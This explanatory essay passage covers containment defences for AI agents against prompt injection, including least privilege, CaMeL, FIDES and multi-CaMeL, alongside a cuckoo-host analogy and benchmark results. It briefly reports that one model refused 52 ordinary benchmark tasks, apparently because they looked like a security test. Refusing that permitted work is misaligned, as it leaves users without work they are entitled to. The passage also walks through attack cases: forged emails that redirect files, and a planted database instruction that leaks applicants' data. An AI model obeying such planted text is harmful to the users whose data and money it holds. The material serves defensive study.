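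OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. It says it is unclear whether any foolproof way to prevent it exists. Fogel, who contributes to OWASP, calls the problem unsolved at a fundamental level.

These are engineering judgements, not proofs. They rest mainly on the fact that current models mix instructions and data, a design that could change. The theorems about filters do not settle the matter either, because they do not rule out defences as powerful as the model. Even if the problem is "never fully solved", attacks could become so rare and expensive that few criminals bother, and agents could stay in use, just as banks still operate despite fraud.

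The acceptable failure rate depends on how much damage a single successful attack can do. A rate of 0.21% might be acceptable for an agent that sorts newsletters, but not for one that can empty an account. Willison thinks the developers' training has made injection attacks much harder to carry out, but he still advises against deploying an agent where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

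## Limiting the damage a deceived agent can do

The loss that an agent's user can expect from hostile content is

number of attacks × chance that each one succeeds × loss from each success.

Containment limits what an agent can do or lose once an attack has fooled it, so each successful attack does less damage. Detection (recognising a fake), refusal (declining to act on it) and authentication (checking who sent it) instead make attacks less likely to succeed.

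Suppose that one hostile email in 500 fools an agent, and that each success costs its user $50,000. A thousand hostile emails would then cost about $100,000. If the agent could pay out no more than $100 per email, they would cost about $200. Without the limit, the agent's error rate would have to fall to one in 250,000 to keep losses that low. The limit also protects a user who has misjudged the error rate, because even if every email succeeded, the loss would be $100,000 instead of $50 million.

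### Resistance and tolerance in cuckoo hosts

Biologists similarly distinguish *resistance*, which makes a successful attack less likely, from *tolerance*, which reduces the harm from an attack that succeeds. Egg rejection is a form of resistance. *An experimental test of host's life history traits modulation* (Expósito-Granados, Parejo and colleagues, 2017) mentions two possible examples of tolerance, in which hosts lay larger clutches or lay fewer eggs at a time but nest more often.

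Nesting more often can protect a bird from losing everything. Suppose cuckoos destroy the brood in 30% of nests. A bird that lays six eggs in one nest keeps an average of 4.2 eggs, and so does a bird that lays three in each of two nests. But the first bird loses all its eggs 30% of the time and the second only 9%, if the risks to the two nests are independent.

How much a host can save depends on its parasite. A common cuckoo chick throws every other egg and chick out of the nest, so a reed warbler that accepts one can only try again with a new brood. Davies suggests that hosts in Australia may accept parasites partly because the long breeding season there reduces their losses. Great spotted cuckoo chicks don't evict their nestmates, so their magpie hosts may raise some of their own young too, although few magpie chicks survive in parasitised nests.

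At one site in southern Spain, great spotted cuckoos parasitise 16% to 66% of magpie nests, depending on the year. Magpies reject only about 5% of real cuckoo eggs. An earlier comparison of magpie populations measured how many fewer young the birds raised for each additional cuckoo egg in the nest. The losses were smaller in populations where cuckoos were more common, which suggests that those populations had evolved tolerance.

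Expósito-Granados and colleagues tested whether individual magpies adjust to the threat of cuckoos. They played cuckoo calls near 23 nests, a harmless bird's calls near 14, and nothing near 17. Magpies that heard cuckoos did not lay more or larger eggs, nor did they reject more plaster eggs. They may still have some tolerance that doesn't depend on hearing cuckoos.

*Can hosts tolerate avian brood parasites?* (Avilés, 2018) concluded that evidence for true tolerance is scarce and inconclusive. A reply, *When resistance is futile*, agrees that biologists have neglected tolerance and gives the example of host chicks that are better at competing with a parasite. Biologists have found much less evidence for tolerance than for egg rejection, but they have also looked for it much less.

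### What each defence does to the exploiter

Suppose an undefended host falls victim to a parasite with probability q and loses L in fitness when it does. A resistance gene that halves q and a tolerance gene that halves L each save the host qL/2 on average. If carrying either gene lowers the host's fitness by k, the gene spreads only while qL/2 is greater than k. With L = 1 and k = 0.1, q must be above 0.2.

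As a resistance gene spreads, parasites reproduce less and q falls. Once q reaches 0.2, the gene stops spreading, so resistant and undefended hosts can persist side by side. A tolerance gene does not stop parasites from reproducing, so q stays level or rises, and the gene can spread to the whole population. *Tolerance to Plant Pathogens* describes the model by Roy and Kirchner that makes these predictions.

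Real animals don't fit the theory neatly, since many species still vary in tolerance. *Vertebrate defense against parasites* suggests that a trade-off between tolerance and resistance might explain this, having found that the least resistant hosts of an eye parasite had less damage per parasite. Tolerance may not end the contest either. *The Coevolution of Virulence* argues that tolerance changes which parasites do best, so the parasites evolve in response.

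Limiting the damage from a parasite can be a better strategy than fighting it. *Animal Defenses against Infectious Agents* points out that pathogens usually have much shorter generations than their hosts, so they tend to stay ahead of them, and that attacking pathogens can also injure the host.

Some forms of containment in software can discourage attacks, while others only reduce the harm to the victim. A payment limit reduces the thief's gain as well as the user's loss, so it discourages attacks much as resistance does. A backup lets the victim recover deleted files, but an attacker who copied them first gains just as much as before. Attacks may even become more common if backups make people comfortable giving agents riskier work.

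### Taking away dangerous permissions

The simplest form of containment is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions* (alokrm, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that summarises a customer's support ticket. The assistant needs to read the ticket, but a sentence in the ticket telling it to send an email does not give it permission to do so. Ordinary software outside the language model should enforce this limit, so that the email is blocked even if the model tries to send it.

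Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage whatever wording an attacker uses, as long as the attacker can't alter the software that checks permissions. It does not stop the agent from misusing the permissions it has. It also suits a narrow job better than a general assistant, whose user may ask for almost anything.

Other rules restrict combinations of permissions. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe each attack as joining an untrusted source, such as a web page, to a dangerous "sink", such as a tool that deletes files. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison warns against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find a secret and send it out. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft.

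Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* is broader. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, it recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can communicate externally or change something outside the conversation.

Willison objects in *New prompt injection papers* that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a public web page could be tricked into defacing it. The rule also excludes many useful agents. An email assistant has all three properties because it reads messages from strangers, has access to private correspondence and sends replies.

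### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023 Willison proposed a way for an agent to keep all three. His "dual LLM" design uses two language models, a planner that decides which tools to use but never receives untrusted text, and a reader that processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, adds a record of where each piece of information came from and who may see it.

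Suppose that a user tells an assistant, "Dana has emailed asking for a file. Send it to the address she gives." CaMeL would handle this as follows:

1. The planner sees only the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that gets Dana's latest email, extracts the file name and address, gets the file and sends it.
2. The *interpreter*, ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the email and stores its text out of the planner's sight.
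3. The reader extracts the file name and the address.
4. The interpreter labels both as coming from an email. It also labels the file with the people allowed to read it, in this case the user and Dana.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule that every recipient must be on the file's list of readers. If the address is Dana's, it sends the file.

Now suppose that an attacker has forged the email:

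| What the attacker puts in the email | What happens |
|---|---|
| An instruction to send the payroll file as well | Nothing, because the program contains no such step |
| The attacker's own address instead of Dana's | The interpreter refuses to send the file, because the attacker is not on its list of readers |
| The name of another file that Dana may read | Dana receives the wrong file |

Separating the planner from the reader is enough to stop the extra instruction but not the false address, because the program still runs as planned, with a value the attacker chose. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL's rules can block changes like this. They can also block a genuine request, for instance if Dana writes from a new personal address to ask for the file. The wrong file still gets through because sending it breaks no rule.

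CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to the program, even if the text completely fools the model that reads it. The guarantee covers an attacker who can write anything in the content the agent reads but can't alter the user's request, the tool descriptions or the interpreter. If the program contains a choice, such as replying only to urgent emails, the attacker can still influence which branch the program takes.

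The interpreter applies each rule only when the program is about to use a tool. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it starts. For example, a company might require its security team to approve any plan to disconnect a computer from the network. If the program leaves out that approval, CaMeLoT finds a sequence of steps that breaks the rule and sends it to the planner so that the planner can fix the program. The check models repeated steps only approximately, so it may reject some safe programs.

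This design can't handle tasks in which the untrusted text itself specifies the necessary actions, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies as a basic limit. For example, if the user says only "do what Dana's email asks", the planner can't write the program without reading the email.

### Labels that follow information

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is more flexible. Its planner chooses one step at a time. FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner by default, but the planner can ask to see it. If it does, FIDES marks the rest of the session as untrusted and blocks the agent from taking important actions, such as making payments.

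Each piece of information carries labels for secrecy and trust, which pass to anything derived from it. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document, and Bob, Cara and Dev may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both. The summary's trust label lists everyone who could have written part of either document, because any of them could have influenced the summary.

FIDES prevents an agent from copying secret information to someone who isn't allowed to see it, but people may still infer some of it from what the agent does. An observer who sees the agent cancel a meeting right after receiving a confidential email might guess what the email was about.

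Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and workplace chat software, and with attacks planted in the content that agents read. With GPT-4o as the language model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Twenty-one succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none succeeded with them on.

That result depends on nearly perfect labels. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and nobody has such a list for real attacks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring also counted three successful attacks on FIDES with its rules on. Costa and colleagues discounted cases in which the rules had blocked or permitted the action, or in which the attack had changed only some text.

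The protection reduced the share of tasks the agents completed when there was no attack:

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES usually lost less performance than an ordinary agent under the same kind of rules. Many of its failures on banking tasks were by design, because the tasks involved reading a file and following its instructions. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o failed to use hidden information correctly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

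### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly divide work between several agents, which creates a gap in CaMeL's protection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a main agent instructed a database agent and a messaging agent. Each agent used CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the information to an outside address.

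The database agent and the main agent both treated the planted text as untrusted. But the main agent then pasted the summary into a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the applicants' details to the outside address as well as to Julie. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted source has this weakness for some user requests.

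Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter does not let an agent include anything it got from a tool in its instructions to another agent. The researchers adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and tested five language models, with 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The results for four of them were:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
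|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL with any of the five models. The task figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 tasks. It refused the other 52 even without an attack, perhaps because the benchmark looked like a security test.

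Multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's task completion rate by 21 percentage points, and no attack in the experiment had succeeded without it. The case for protecting such a model therefore depends on the guarantee against attacks outside the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that stronger, adaptive attacks have beaten every leading model in large public tests. They also ran CaMeL without any rules about who may receive information, so the results show only how well it prevents added steps. Adding such rules might lower the completion rate further.

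The strongest models generally lost less performance than the weaker ones, but the pattern was uneven. On a second benchmark simulating industrial maintenance, multi-CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed from 87.5% to 79.5% for GPT-5.5 and from 88.4% to 67.9% for Fable 5. Most failures happened because the planner had to write its program before seeing any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent can't change its plan when it finds something unexpected and can follow only the paths already written into its program.

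### What a verified sender adds

Authentication would stop the forged email in the example with Dana. With a *digital signature*, the sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and anyone can check the code with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly that text. Unlike the call that a fairy-wren mother repeats beside a cuckoo's egg, the signature does not reveal the secret key to eavesdroppers.

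Email has a weaker check called DMARC, which tests whether a message really comes from the domain after the @ sign in the sender's address. It doesn't show who wrote the message, and an attacker can register a similar-looking domain that passes. It can still help an agent choose between sources. In one AgentDojo task, a user wanted a password-reset link from a crowded inbox, and FIDES failed because it couldn't tell trusted senders from untrusted ones. Costa and colleagues suggest that a planner could return only links from trusted addresses.

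Verifying the sender can make it nearly certain who wrote an instruction, but it is weak evidence that the message is true. A real supplier can sign an inflated invoice. A criminal who has taken over a colleague's account can send emails that pass every check. An honest colleague may forward a document without noticing the instruction hidden in it, so an agent should not trust every word of a message just because it trusts the sender.

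### What containment leaves to perception

A well-contained agent might not need robust perception if an attacker gained nothing by deceiving it. That would require every harmful result to involve an action that its containment rules forbid.

A misleading summary can do harm without breaking any rule. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the model reading it produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person, as planned. A subtler attack might make an assistant falsely report that a contract contains no penalty clause. The user could then sign the contract, and no limit on the agent's permissions would prevent that.

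Separating the planner from the reader can make errors harder to notice, even without an attack. In some of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, where nobody had attacked the system, an agent that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for similar ones. The main agent's program used these data anyway, because its planner had written the program before the answer arrived.

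Many useful tasks also require an agent to act on what a stranger has written. Costa and colleagues propose letting the planner see only a yes-or-no answer from the reader, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. That answer is too short to carry a planted instruction, so the planner could then add the meeting to a calendar fairly safely. But if the question is whether an invoice is due, a wrong answer can release a payment. They did not include this feature in their AgentDojo tests.

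A designer can require the user's approval for risky actions, but Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to "confirmation fatigue" and that attackers can manipulate the user too. If one request in 10,000 is hostile and a careful check takes a minute, the user would spend about 167 hours on checks for every hostile request, so people might start approving requests by habit. alokrm recommends tying each approval to the exact action, including its recipient and contents, and keeping the approval record out of the model's control. Otherwise, a deceived agent could get approval for one action and carry out another.

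Containment also depends on labelling information correctly. Costa and colleagues assume that only the sender and recipients of an email may read it, although someone may have shared it more widely. They also mention that a system might label a document as trusted if a classifier finds no planted instructions in it. An attacker who fools the classifier also gets past the rules, so the system again depends on robust perception.

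Finally, the software that enforces the rules can have flaws. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can label a value as trusted even when untrusted text indirectly determined it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adds that designers often deliberately relax a system's guarantee to keep the system usable, and that reviewers need to examine those exceptions closely. Isolation can also fail through misconfiguration, for instance if someone leaves a supposedly sealed test environment connected to the internet.
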